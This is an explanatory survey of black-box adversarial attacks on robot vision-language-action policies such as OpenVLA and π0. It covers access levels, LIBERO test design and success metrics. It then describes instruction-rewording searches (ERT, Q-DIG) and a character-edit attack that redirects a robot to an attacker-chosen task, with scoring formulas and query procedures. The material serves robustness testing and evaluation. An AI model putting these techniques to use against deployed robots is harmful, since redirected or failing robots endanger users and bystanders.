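# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Robot Foundation Policies

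## Robot foundation policies and what an attacker without gradients can observe

A robot foundation policy is a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket". In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. It is called a foundation policy because developers first train one network on demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then adapt it to a particular robot with a smaller set of examples. Most are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built from vision-language models, networks that can answer questions about pictures after training on images and text from the internet. Developers then train the network further to output robot movements.

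Attackers and testers can try to make a robot controlled by a foundation policy fail by changing its inputs, such as by rewording the instruction, putting a printed picture on the table or moving objects around. The most direct methods for designing these changes need the network's weights, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial robot. An attacker with black-box access can use only the policy's behaviour. Which methods will work depends on how much of that behaviour the attacker can observe, which in turn depends on how the policy runs.

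### How a VLA model moves a robot

Many attack studies target OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters and public weights. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the model's three parts. A visual encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the image and the instruction as one sequence and produces an action. The developers trained the model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, adjusting the weights until its actions matched the recorded ones.

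An action here is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out that OpenVLA receives one image and the instruction at each step, with no history, so the next movement depends only on the current image and the instruction.

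Newer policies predict a block of several actions at once, called an action chunk. The model in *$\pi_0$* (2024) takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and returns 50 future actions. The policy in *RoboQuest* (2026) takes three camera views and predicts 20 actions, which cover one second of movement. A robot can execute only part of a chunk before making a new observation. In *$\Delta$ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a version of the later model $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts ten actions, executes five of them and then predicts again from a new observation.

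The robot executes each chunk of actions without using new camera images, so one bad prediction lasts for as many steps as the robot executes before predicting again. The policy then receives a new image and may correct itself. An attack that is present only for an instant therefore has limited influence, whereas an altered instruction is part of the input to every prediction in the rollout, and a patch is part of the input to every prediction made while it is in view. Errors also affect later predictions, because an arm that has drifted produces images unlike those in the demonstrations, and the policy uses those images to make its next prediction.

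### Action tokens and flow matching

A language model outputs text as discrete tokens, but a robot arm needs continuous numbers. VLA models produce these numbers in two main ways.

The most common way to turn actions into tokens, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), is to divide the range of each number into bins, typically 256, and treat each bin as a token. OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training data into equal bins, which replace the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model then predicts seven action tokens as it would predict words. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a difference of about 0.007 between neighbouring bins, so an attack that pushes a prediction into the next bin changes the token but barely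 changes the movement.

Binning works poorly for fast, fine movements. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict smooth curves, and sampled the same curves more and more densely. The predictions were good with few samples, but with many, consecutive values were so alike that the network ended up copying the first one. *FAST* therefore compresses a whole chunk before turning it into tokens. It applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, which rewrites each dimension of the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Scaling and rounding then set most of the wave strengths to zero, and byte-pair encoding, a standard text-compression method, merges frequent combinations of the remaining numbers into tokens. The resulting policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, generates the tokens one after another, slow waves first, and a decoder reverses the steps.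 A single wrong token can therefore distort the whole chunk, whereas in OpenVLA it alters one dimension of one step.

$\pi_0$ itself generates no action tokens in this sense. It uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, the developers mix a real chunk $\mathbf{A}$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in the proportion $\tau\mathbf{A} + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the chunk. (The paper prints this direction with the opposite sign, but its own rule for generating actions needs the one given here.) At run time the model starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the learned direction $v_\theta$, given the observation $\mathbf{o}$:

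$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}), \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

A separate, smaller set of weights, the action expert, does this using what the vision-language part has computed. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) keeps this design. Training now often combines both output formats. For example, the model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) learns to predict both FAST tokens and continuous actions, though the action expert generates the actions without access to the tokens.

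An attacker with the weights needs different mathematics for the two designs, because a token model assigns a probability to every bin and a flow-matching model does not. A black-box attacker sees continuous movements from both and can compare them with the movements they want. However, a flow-matching policy starts each prediction from fresh noise, so the same image and instruction can yield slightly different chunks unless the operator fixes the random seed. A black-box attacker has to average over that variation or risk mistaking it for an effect of the attack.

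### LIBERO

Most of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*, which has 130 tasks for a robot arm, each with an instruction, a starting scene and 50 human demonstrations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created it for research on robots that learn one task after another. Attack studies take a policy already fine-tuned on LIBERO and test whether it still completes the tasks under attack.

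A short logical formula defines success in each task. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the formula requires that the drawer is open and that the bowl is in it, and the simulation stops as soon as both hold. The formula checks nothing else, so a robot that knocks a plate off the table on its way to the drawer still counts as successful if it completes the task.

Four suites of ten tasks each have become standard:

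- In Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and the instruction picks one out by its location.
- In Object, every task is to pick up and place something, and the object differs from task to task.
- In Goal, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, and only the goal differs.
- Long contains tasks of several steps, such as putting two groceries into a basket. Liu and colleagues split it off from a larger suite of 100 mixed tasks, and *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes it as the hardest of the four.

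Goal is especially relevant to tests of instructions because the opening picture is the same whether the robot should open a drawer or move a bowl, so only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. In the other suites, the picture reveals much of the task. A policy trained on the Spatial tasks has already learned that a bowl must end up on a plate, and may be able to infer which bowl from the layout. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It used a trained attacker, described in a later section, to edit the instructions given to six policies. Success fell by an average of 48.9 percentage points on Goal, compared with 8.9 on both Spatial and Object.

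A shared starting scene also makes failures in Goal easier to interpret. The tester can check the end state against the formulas of the other nine tasks to see whether the robot completed a different task or none at all.

### White-box access and three grades of black-box access

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong or unintended output. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition, which excludes accidental disturbances such as glare on the lens.

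An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture, weights, internal activations and gradients, of which the gradients matter most. Suppose the attacker wants a patch that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The patch has about 2,500 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker has to choose about 7,500 numbers. The attacker defines a loss that shrinks as the robot's action approaches the attacker's target action. A single backward pass through the network then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 7,500 values. Wang and colleagues use gradients to improve their patches step by step, while randomly rotating and skewing them so that they still work when the viewpoint changes.

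Without gradients, an attacker would need around 7,500 trials to measure the same slopes one value at a time for a single step. Much of the work on black-box attacks consists of ways to avoid running that many trials. Yan and colleagues define a "black-box" attacker as one who observes only the model's outputs, whether actions, trajectories or scores. This category is too broad for a tester, because an attacker who sees every predicted action differs from one with no access to the victim model at least as much as a white-box attacker differs from a black-box one.

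Action queries are the most generous grade. The attacker sends an image and an instruction (and joint angles, for a policy that uses them) and receives the predicted action or chunk. No robot has to move. The attacker can pick the images freely, paste the same candidate patch $p$ into $B$ of them, and compute how far the predicted actions $\hat{a}_b(p)$ lie from a chosen target action $a^{\star}$:

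$$L(p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \lVert \hat{a}_b(p) - a^{\star} \rVert^2.$$

This score drops slightly with each slight improvement to the patch, even while the patch is still ineffective. The attacker can therefore try random variations, see which lower the score, and use the results to estimate the direction in which to change the patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds its patches on such an estimate, using 204,800 queries per patch by default.

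Action queries alone don't reveal whether the robot would fail. A large prediction error may be harmless at some moments, while a small one may matter just as the gripper closes. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when training policies. One training method sometimes had the lowest prediction error but still completed few tasks, and they concluded that only the success rate shows whether a policy is good.

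With rollout outcomes only, the attacker submits an instruction or a scene, waits for the attempt to finish, and learns how it went. Wu and colleagues assume this level of access and argue that it is often all an outsider gets. The attacker can now measure task failure directly, but each measurement requires a full attempt, which took about 104 steps on Goal and 355 on Long in their unattacked runs. The result may be a single yes or no. In that case, the attacker can't tell which word caused a failure or when the robot went wrong, and if no candidate disturbs the robot, the attacker can't tell which came closest. Outcomes are still enough to rank candidates, guide an evolutionary search, or serve as the reward for training another model as the attacker.

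This grade of access is less clearly defined in simulation. A person watching a real robot can see that it dropped the cup and how long it took. Wu and colleagues also record collisions, joint-limit violations, excessive force and the history of the success conditions, most of which an onlooker could not observe on a real robot. A "rollout-only" attacker in a paper may therefore receive much more information than an onlooker would, so a tester should list the exact signals that the attacker received.

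An attacker who has no contact with the victim model can compute nothing about it before the attack. The attacker instead works on a surrogate, an open model with all its gradients available, and hopes that what fools the surrogate will also fool the victim. Han and colleagues caution that this transfer may weaken when the two models differ in architecture or in how they represent actions. This level of access is the hardest for the victim's owner to notice, since there are no suspicious queries to detect.

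Studies vary widely in how much the surrogate differs from the victim. Wang and colleagues built patches on one OpenVLA model and used them on others fine-tuned for different LIBERO suites. Those victims share the surrogate's architecture and original training, so success on them supports a narrower claim than success on an unrelated model would. Yan and colleagues note that some attacks need only the visual encoder's weights. OpenVLA's encoders started as public models, but its developers found it crucial to keep training them along with the rest of the model, so the public weights no longer quite match the victim's. A single study can also involve more than one kind of attack setting. Wu and colleagues trained their attacker on rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and then tried it on five other policies. The result on $\pi_{0.5}$ comes from rollout access, while the results on the other five test transfer.

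### What a test must fix in advance

A policy that passes a test against one kind of attacker may fail immediately against another, so the tester has to write down the attacker's capabilities and goals before the first rollout. Choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to report whichever setting gave the largest number.

An attacker may control the instruction, a patch within the camera's view, or the arrangement of the scene. Han and colleagues allow a single patch and forbid changes to the instruction, the robot's state and the training data. The number of cameras also affects how much of the model's visual input a patch can reach. OpenVLA takes one image, so a patch in that image is in all of the model's visual input. Robots in the $\pi_0$ experiments have two or three cameras, some of them on the wrist, so a paper patch on the table may fill one view and be absent from another.

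The budget limits how much the attacker may change and how often the attacker may try. For patches, it includes the share of the image covered. In a white-box test by Han and colleagues, a patch covering 1% of the image had only a modest effect, but 77% of rollouts failed when it covered 2%. Queries and rollouts can simply be counted. For instructions, the usual limit is the edit distance, which is the minimum number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into the other. Wu and colleagues allow 200 character edits. The orange juice instruction quoted at the start has 51 characters, so this budget would let an attacker replace it with any sentence of up to 200 characters. However, Wu and colleagues' trained attacker changed only 13 characters on average when aiming at task failure.

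The plan also needs to state the time limit, because it helps determine which rollouts count as failures. Wang and colleagues stop a rollout at the longest duration found in the suite's training data. Yan and colleagues give a limit of 200 control steps. The six policies that Wu and colleagues tested averaged between 321 and 431 steps in Long without any attack, so most of those attempts would count as failures under a 200-step limit.

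Next comes the goal. The studies pursue several, and an attack that achieves one may miss the others:

- Task failure: the robot does not complete the task in time.
- Needlessly long execution: the robot takes many more steps than usual, whether or not it finishes.
- Constraint violations: the robot collides with things, presses too hard or strains its joints.
- A chosen action: the robot does what the attacker picked, for instance standing still or moving forward.
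- A different task: the robot carries out some other complete task, say opening the drawer when the user asked for the bowl.

Wang and colleagues show that an attacker can force a chosen action while the robot still completes the user's task, such as putting juice in a basket. They built patches that each hold one of the seven action numbers at zero. Suppressing movement along any one direction made nearly every rollout fail, but suppressing rotation about one particular axis left about a third of them successful, because many tasks do not need that rotation.

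The last rule, and the most important for instructions, is the validity rule, which requires the altered instruction to still describe the original task. Otherwise, a policy can fail the test by doing what it was told. Yan and colleagues' edits include replacing "red" with "blue", replacing "large" with "small", and adding "not". If the user's task concerns a red cup but the attacked instruction names a blue one, the success check records a failure when the robot picks up the blue cup. Vaguer wording raises a related problem, because a person might not know what to pick up either after "the black bowl" becomes "the one". Yan and colleagues found that, on Spatial, attacks succeeded more often the further the new sentence had moved from the original meaning. Some of those successes reflect real fragility, but others probably occurred because the new sentence asked for something different.

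An edit limit cannot replace this rule, because adding "not" takes only four characters, including the space. Requiring edits to be well formed cannot replace it either. Wu and colleagues restrict their attacker to valid uses of its editing tools and penalise conspicuous changes, but the tools can still swap attributes and add objectives. A workable check is to show the altered sentence and the scene to people who have not seen the rollout, and ask them which task they would carry out. This check is essential in Goal, because a small change of wording can name another task that is possible in the same scene.

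Patch and scene attacks also need constraints. Wang and colleagues place their patches where they do not cover objects or the robot, because an attack that succeeds by hiding an object, such as a bowl, proves little. An attack that rearranges the scene must leave the task possible.

### The measures

Let $S_{\text{clean}}$ be the share of rollouts that succeed without the attack and $S_{\text{attack}}$ the share that succeed with it. With $N$ attacked rollouts, of which $N_{\text{fail}}$ fail,

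$$\text{failure rate under attack} = \frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{N} = 1 - S_{\text{attack}},$$

$$\text{drop in success} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attack}}.$$

The failure rate under attack equals the drop in success plus the failure rate without any attack. For a policy that almost never fails on its own, the two measures nearly agree. For a mediocre one they can be far apart, and here the literature sets a trap, because both go by the name "attack success rate". Wu and colleagues use it for the drop in success. Han and colleagues use it for the failure rate under attack. Yan and colleagues report a failure rate and add that one can also read it as the attack success rate. Converting three published averages on LIBERO shows how much depends on the choice:

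| Study and attack | Published as | Failure rate without attack | Failure rate under attack | Drop in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, edited instructions, six policies | attack success rate of 20.6% | 6.1% | 26.7% | 20.6 |
| Han and colleagues, black-box patch, OpenVLA | attack success rate of 86.0% | 23.5% | 86.0% | 62.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, white-box patch against the direction of movement, OpenVLA | failure rate of 89.7% | 23.5% | 89.7% | 66.2 |

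Baseline failures inflate attack success rates most in Long. The OpenVLA model that Wang and colleagues tested failed 46.3% of Long rollouts with unaltered images and 48.4% with a patch of random noise. A paper could accurately report the noise patch as an attack with a 48% success rate, even though the patch raised the failure rate by only about two percentage points. Any report should therefore give the task success rate both with and without the attack. Reports on patch attacks should also include a clean-patch control, which is a run with an ordinary picture of the same size in view.

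The drop in success is a net figure. Because runs vary, a few rollouts that failed without the attack may succeed with it, which offsets some of the new failures. Where the tester can pair runs by starting scene, it helps to count separately the scenes where the clean run succeeded and the attacked run failed. Wu and colleagues use that event as the training reward for task failure.

For slow execution and unsafe movement, Wu and colleagues divide averages. With $\bar{L}$ for the mean number of steps in a rollout and $\bar{V}$ for the mean number of constraint violations,

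$$\text{ratio of action length} = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\bar{L}_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{ratio of constraint violations} = \frac{\bar{V}_{\text{attack}}}{\bar{V}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A length ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio combines rollouts that succeeded slowly with rollouts that failed and ran until the time limit. If many failed, it largely reflects the failure rate and grows with the time limit the tester chose, so the ratio should also be reported for successful rollouts alone.

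The ratio of violations under attack to violations without attack can fall below 1. It was 0.27 for InternVLA-M1 in Spatial, possibly because a robot that never reaches the objects has little to collide with. Unattacked rollouts in that study averaged 618 violations over roughly 184 steps, more than three per step, in policies that completed 94% of their tasks. Thresholds that register so many violations in normal work will count many harmless events, so the average increase of a third that Wu and colleagues report does not necessarily mean that a safe robot became dangerous.

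When the attacker wants a chosen action, the measure is the share of steps that match it. Han and colleagues call it attack precision. If rollout $i$ lasts $T^{(i)}$ steps and $T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}$ of them match the target action,

$$\text{share of matching steps} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}}{T^{(i)}}.$$

The tester must state how close a continuous movement has to come to the target to count as a match. A reported match rate also means little without the baseline. OpenVLA matched the target on 25% of steps with no patch in view, presumably because a robot arm is nearly still for part of any task.

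An attacker without a particular target action can measure how far the robot's action deviates from the correct one. Wang and colleagues divide the deviation at each step by the largest deviation possible in that dimension and average the results. This measure requires a known correct action, so it works on recorded demonstrations but not on a free-running robot. One patch they built in simulation reached only 17.9% on this scale for the three position dimensions, but every LIBERO rollout with it failed.

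## Finding instructions that make the robot fail

An outsider can usually change the instruction more easily than any other input, and changing one word can be enough to make the robot fail. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) compares instructions that ask for the same thing and differ by a single edit. On LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in all 50 rollouts with "switch on the stove" and in only one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. Even capitalization affected the older $\pi_0$. In SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real-robot tests, its success rate rose by 44 percentage points when "Pepsi" became "pepsi".

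Luck cannot explain a gap between 50 successes and one, but it can explain some of the smaller gaps. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of instructions on $\pi_{0.5}$ at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about 21 pairs should show a significant gap by chance. On tasks from the policy's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points, but on other LIBERO tasks only 5% did, which is roughly what chance would produce. Convoluted rewordings also cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the others. The policy seems to depend on exact wording mainly on tasks where fine-tuning has taught it to use the wording at all. Even on the other tasks, though, the best phrasings from a three-round search raised success from 52% to 66%.

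Policies also differ in what makes them fail, so a list of failing instructions for one policy may be of little use against another. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports tests that added a reason for the request to each instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous action chunks, completed 19 of 20 rollouts with the bare instruction and 19 of 20 with twenty filler words after it. With a reason attached, it failed all 560 rollouts. The filler result shows that length alone did not cause the failures. Harmful content was not necessary either, since harmless reasons of 12 to 14 words had the same effect. In the same experiment, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 673 of 700 rollouts, although the phrase "hot plate" makes it fail.

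### Few phrasings in the training data

The likely cause is that the datasets repeat the same instructions many times. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, counted the distinct instructions in five datasets used to train or test VLA models. In each, distinct instructions made up less than 2% of the entries. LIBERO has about 6,500 demonstrations but only 112 distinct instructions, which use 79 different words. RT-1, a large collection of kitchen tasks, has 577 distinct instructions and 49 different words across 3.7 million entries. By comparison, the share of distinct instructions is about 80% in ALFRED, a dataset of household tasks with more emphasis on language.

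A policy fine-tuned on LIBERO is therefore trained on about 50 demonstrations of each instruction, always worded identically. It can fit this data by recognising the sentence, or one word in it, without learning which other words mean the same. The underlying language model may well represent a hot plate as a kind of stove, but fine-tuning does not require the robot's actions to depend on that. Fewer than 1% of the commands contained a negation, so policies have had little opportunity to learn how "not" should change their actions.

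Wanna and colleagues trained no policies, so their counts cannot show that repetition causes the failures. *In-Context VLA* (2026) comes closer to testing this by training one version of a policy on language from a single template and another on varied wording with the same meaning. Paraphrased instructions lowered the first version's success rate from 95.8% to 77.2% and the second's from 97.4% to 94.6%. But repetition is probably not the whole explanation. The $\pi_0$ policy that Watts and Cui tested had already been fine-tuned on rephrased instructions, and a single edit could still change its success rate by 61 points.

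Wording matters much less when the policy can infer the task from the scene, as Wu and colleagues' results on Spatial suggested. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, found that policies solved LIBERO-Spatial tasks from the camera images alone, so they ran their LIBERO experiments on Goal instead. A tester who rewords the Spatial instructions and sees no failures has therefore learned little about how well the policy understands language. Watts and Cui cite an earlier study in which LIBERO policies kept succeeding even with nonsensical instructions, because they repeated a memorised movement.

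### Rephrasing and Embodied Red Teaming

The simplest search uses no feedback from the robot. The tester asks a language model for, say, ten rewordings of the original instruction and runs each of them. This takes little effort and is a sensible first test, but the language model has no information about the scene or the results, and its rewordings tend to stay close to the original.

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, added the scene and the robot's results to the information used to generate instructions. In Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene, a brief task name such as "open_drawer", and a request for instructions that describe the task correctly, resemble what users would say and challenge the robot. GPT-4o writes five sets, and the program keeps the most varied one. The robot attempts every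 instruction in that set, and those that fail go into the next prompt as examples to imitate. The prompts never include the benchmark's own instruction, which Karnik and colleagues suspect would make the new instructions more like the training data.

They first tested 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy much smaller than OpenVLA, on the simulated benchmark CALVIN. Success fell from about 90% with the benchmark's instructions to 67% with plain rephrasings and 53% with ERT's instructions. Instructions found on this policy also lowered the success of a second one, GR-1. OpenVLA's success at picking up a Coke can in SimplerEnv fell from 76.0% to 30.8%. The OpenVLA result came from the first batch of instructions, which were generated from a picture and a well-chosen prompt before any failures had been added to the prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of the feedback loop.

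The loop itself has a weakness: it treats every failure as a success for the search, whatever the reason. A sentence that no longer describes the task will fail reliably and then serve as a model for more such sentences. In the paper's table of the most damaging instructions, the entry for the task "push_into_drawer" tells the robot to identify the drawer and open it fully. A robot that obeyed would fail the test. (The discussion in the same paper assigns this sentence to the task of opening the drawer, where it would be fair.)

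### Q-DIG

Srikanth and colleagues designed Q-DIG to find a wider range of failures and to stay closer to the task. It is a quality diversity search, so it keeps the best instruction of each kind instead of the most damaging ones overall. The archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording: step-by-step instructions, uncommon vocabulary, a tone suited to a human listener, vague adverbs, unnecessary detail about the action, wordiness, slang, and references to senses the robot may lack. Five of these styles come from Karnik and colleagues' analysis of ERT's failures. One iteration runs as follows:

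1. **Select.** The program picks an instruction from the archive. At the start, it uses the original instruction.
2. **Mutate.** GPT-4o receives this instruction, its style, a picture of the starting scene and a target style, and writes new instructions in the target style. It produces five sets of ten, and the program keeps the set whose sentences are least alike.
3. **Roll out.** The policy attempts the task several times with each of the ten instructions, which gives each one a success rate $p$.
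4. **Judge the style.** GPT-4o, in a separate role as judge, assigns each instruction to one of the eight styles. The result may differ from the style that the mutation aimed for.
5. **Update the archive.** An instruction enters the cell for its style if the cell is empty or if its quality score beats that of the instruction already there.

The search ran for three iterations in SimplerEnv and six on LIBERO, but $\pi_{0.5}$ was harder to break and needed twelve. The quality score is

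$$J = p(1-p),$$

which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, drops to 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$, and is 0 at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. An instruction that always fails is thus worth no more than one that always works. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because an instruction that never works may be one that no user would give, or may not describe the task at all. If the robot succeeds half the time, it can evidently do the task under that wording, and the wording is probably what makes it unreliable.

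This protection can also discard useful failures. "Switch on the hot plate", with $p = 0.02$, would score only about 0.02, and any instruction in the same style with a success rate between 2% and 98% would replace it, even though it is a legitimate request and the kind of failure a tester wants to know about. The score is also the same for an instruction that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. A tester who uses Q-DIG should therefore save every instruction that the search tries, along with its success rate, and not just the final archive.

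Q-DIG found more kinds of failure than plain rephrasing or ERT. GPT-4o sorted the instructions from all three methods into the eight styles, and Srikanth and colleagues averaged the results over four runs. On LIBERO, Q-DIG's instructions covered 97% of the styles, compared with 36% for plain rephrasing and 33% for ERT. In SimplerEnv, the figures were 91%, 39% and 33%. This measure favours Q-DIG, since only Q-DIG was given the list of styles to aim for. On a more neutral measure, the overlap of word sequences between instructions, the three methods' instructions were about equally diverse.

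Q-DIG's instructions are also not always the most damaging. The next table gives success rates on Goal for three policies before retraining. Each new instruction was tested 50 times. GR00T N1.6 is a policy from Nvidia.

| Source of the instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain rephrasing | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
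| ERT | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

ERT caused more failures than Q-DIG in two of the three policies, as expected, because ERT searches only for failures. GR00T failed so often on plain rephrasings that a tester would hardly need a more elaborate method to expose the problem.

Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people how human the instructions sounded. For each of five SimplerEnv tasks, participants saw pictures of the start and the goal, then ranked one instruction from each method. Q-DIG had the best average rank, 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for ERT, and both differences were statistically significant. When participants rated each instruction on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored about one point higher than ERT, but its lead over plain rephrasing was not significant. The study supports the claim that Q-DIG's instructions sound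 more natural than ERT's, but the evidence that they sound more natural than plain rephrasing is mixed. Later sections cover real-robot trials of Q-DIG's instructions and their use in retraining.

### One instruction that redirects the robot

ERT and Q-DIG search for instructions that cause any failure. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) pursue the harder goal of making the robot complete a different task of the attacker's choice with an instruction that still reads as the user's request. In their example, the user wants the bowl on the stove, but one stray letter inside the word "stove" makes the robot put it on the plate. The attacker submits the altered instruction before the rollout and changes nothing afterwards.

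The altered instruction must pass four checks. It must differ from the original by at most 12 character edits and be readable. It must not name the attacker's target or contain correcting words such as "instead". It must also preserve the command, so a rule-based parser, a comparison with the list of known commands and a language model must all give the same object, relation and destination as in the original. An attack succeeds only if the instruction passes these checks and the rollout ends with the attacker's task done and the user's task not done.

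The search needs no weights, but it needs much more than rollout outcomes. The attacker must be able to:

- restart the same scene and run many candidate instructions in it,
- record the camera images from those rollouts,
- send the recorded images back to the policy with other instructions and read the predicted actions,
- check the final state of the scene.

The search combines rollouts with action queries and, when gradients are available, can also use them to propose edits. Puthumanaillam and colleagues state that it works without gradients, although their published ablation does not isolate the contribution of gradients. They also acknowledge that assuming query access may overestimate what an attacker could do to a locked-down robot.

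The action queries let the program measure how close a candidate comes before it has redirected anything. For a recorded image $o$, the policy predicts actions $A_b$ for the user's instruction, $A_t$ for a plain request for the attacker's task, and $A_\tau$ for the candidate $\tau$. Let $\ell$ be the average squared difference over the actions that the robot would execute before its next prediction. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two normalised distances are

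$$d_t = \frac{\ell(A_\tau, A_t)}{\ell(A_b, A_t)}, \qquad d_b = \frac{\ell(A_\tau, A_b)}{\ell(A_b, A_t)},$$

and the main part of the score, where lower is better, is

$$\max\{0,\; d_t - d_b + 0.05\}.$$

A candidate that has no effect on the robot has $d_t = 1$ and $d_b = 0$, so it scores 1.05. A candidate that produces exactly the attacker's actions has $d_t = 0$ and $d_b = 1$, so it scores 0. Smaller terms in the score reward closeness to the attacker's actions and penalise each edit.

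In each iteration, the program generates up to 512 candidates with typing errors, moved spaces, added punctuation, look-alike characters or short suffixes. It discards those that break the rules, scores the rest and runs up to 16 of them as full rollouts. It then adds the images from some of those rollouts to its collection and repeats the process, for at most eight iterations. The new images matter because a candidate that changes the robot's first movements also changes the camera images that follow, so a score based only on the original runs may rely on images that would not occur with that candidate.

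Puthumanaillam and colleagues back this design with a bound. Let $\delta_K$ be the distance between the final state of the attacked run and that of a run that reaches the attacker's target, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the difference between the candidate's actions and the target-reaching actions at the $k$-th of $K$ predictions (counting from 0), measured in the state that the attacked run has actually reached. Then

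$$\delta_K \le L_u\left(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \alpha^2\,\epsilon_{K-3} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\epsilon_0\right),$$

where $L_u$ limits how strongly an action can move the scene and $\alpha$ limits how fast two runs drift apart. If $\alpha$ exceeds 1, early differences count most. The proof assumes that small changes in action have proportionately small effects, which may not hold when the gripper makes or loses contact with an object.

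Across nine policies on LIBERO, the attack succeeded in 82.8% (VLA-0) to 97.5% ($\pi_{0.5}$) of eligible episodes, with an average of about 3.4 character edits. Ordinary typing errors are far less dangerous than the edits the attack finds. In an ablation with $\pi_{0.5}$ on Goal, random edits that passed the same checks redirected the robot in 11.7% of episodes, compared with 95.1% for the full search and 79.3% for a version that never added new images. To find out how so few letters could matter, Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced $\pi_{0.5}$'s internal activations for the misspelled destination with those for the correct spelling. The first actions then stopped resembling the attacker's task. The same replacement at words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

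The success rates count only episodes in which the policy completed the user's task with the original instruction and also completed the attacker's task after a plain request. For OpenVLA, plain requests for the attacker's task worked in only 69.4% of cases, so its 91.8% success rate means the attack redirected at most about 64% of all the episodes considered. In simulation, the final check was a single rollout from the same starting scene that the search had used, with a fixed random seed for policies that generate actions from noise. It does not show that the sentence would still work if somebody moved the bowl. The trials on a real SO-100 arm were more demanding, with 15 attempts per condition and objects shifted by up to about 3 cm. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that success at the user's task fell sharply there too, after a search on the physical robot.

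Srikanth and colleagues found that policies could ignore the instruction on Spatial. That is hard to reconcile with a result from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who report that a plain request for a different task worked in 95.9% of Spatial cases with OpenVLA-OFT. This would be impossible for a policy that relied on the images alone. The two groups may have used differently fine-tuned policies. The plain request is a good first test for anyone repeating the attack, since it takes one rollout per scene.

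The second is the reported figure of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack on $\pi_{0.5}$ in Goal. Under the paper's rules, this count includes the two qualifying rollouts. Unattacked Goal rollouts averaged 104 steps in Wu and colleagues' runs, and $\pi_{0.5}$ executes five actions per prediction, so each rollout would take about 21 queries. Two such rollouts would use up the whole count before the search began. Scoring 100 candidates on the 42 images from those rollouts, with the three samples per image that the paper specifies, would add 12,600 queries. A tester should therefore estimate the number of queries from the procedure and disregard the reported figure.

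### What the search costs and how it goes wrong

ERT and Q-DIG are attractive mainly because they need little preparation. An off-the-shelf language model writes the candidate instructions, so the tester doesn't have to train an attacker model. The policy can stay closed as long as someone can see whether each rollout succeeded. Both methods produce sentences that a developer can read, and Q-DIG's archive also shows which styles of wording cause failures. They suit a tester with one policy and a handful of tasks, but are less attractive for many tasks because the search starts over for each one.

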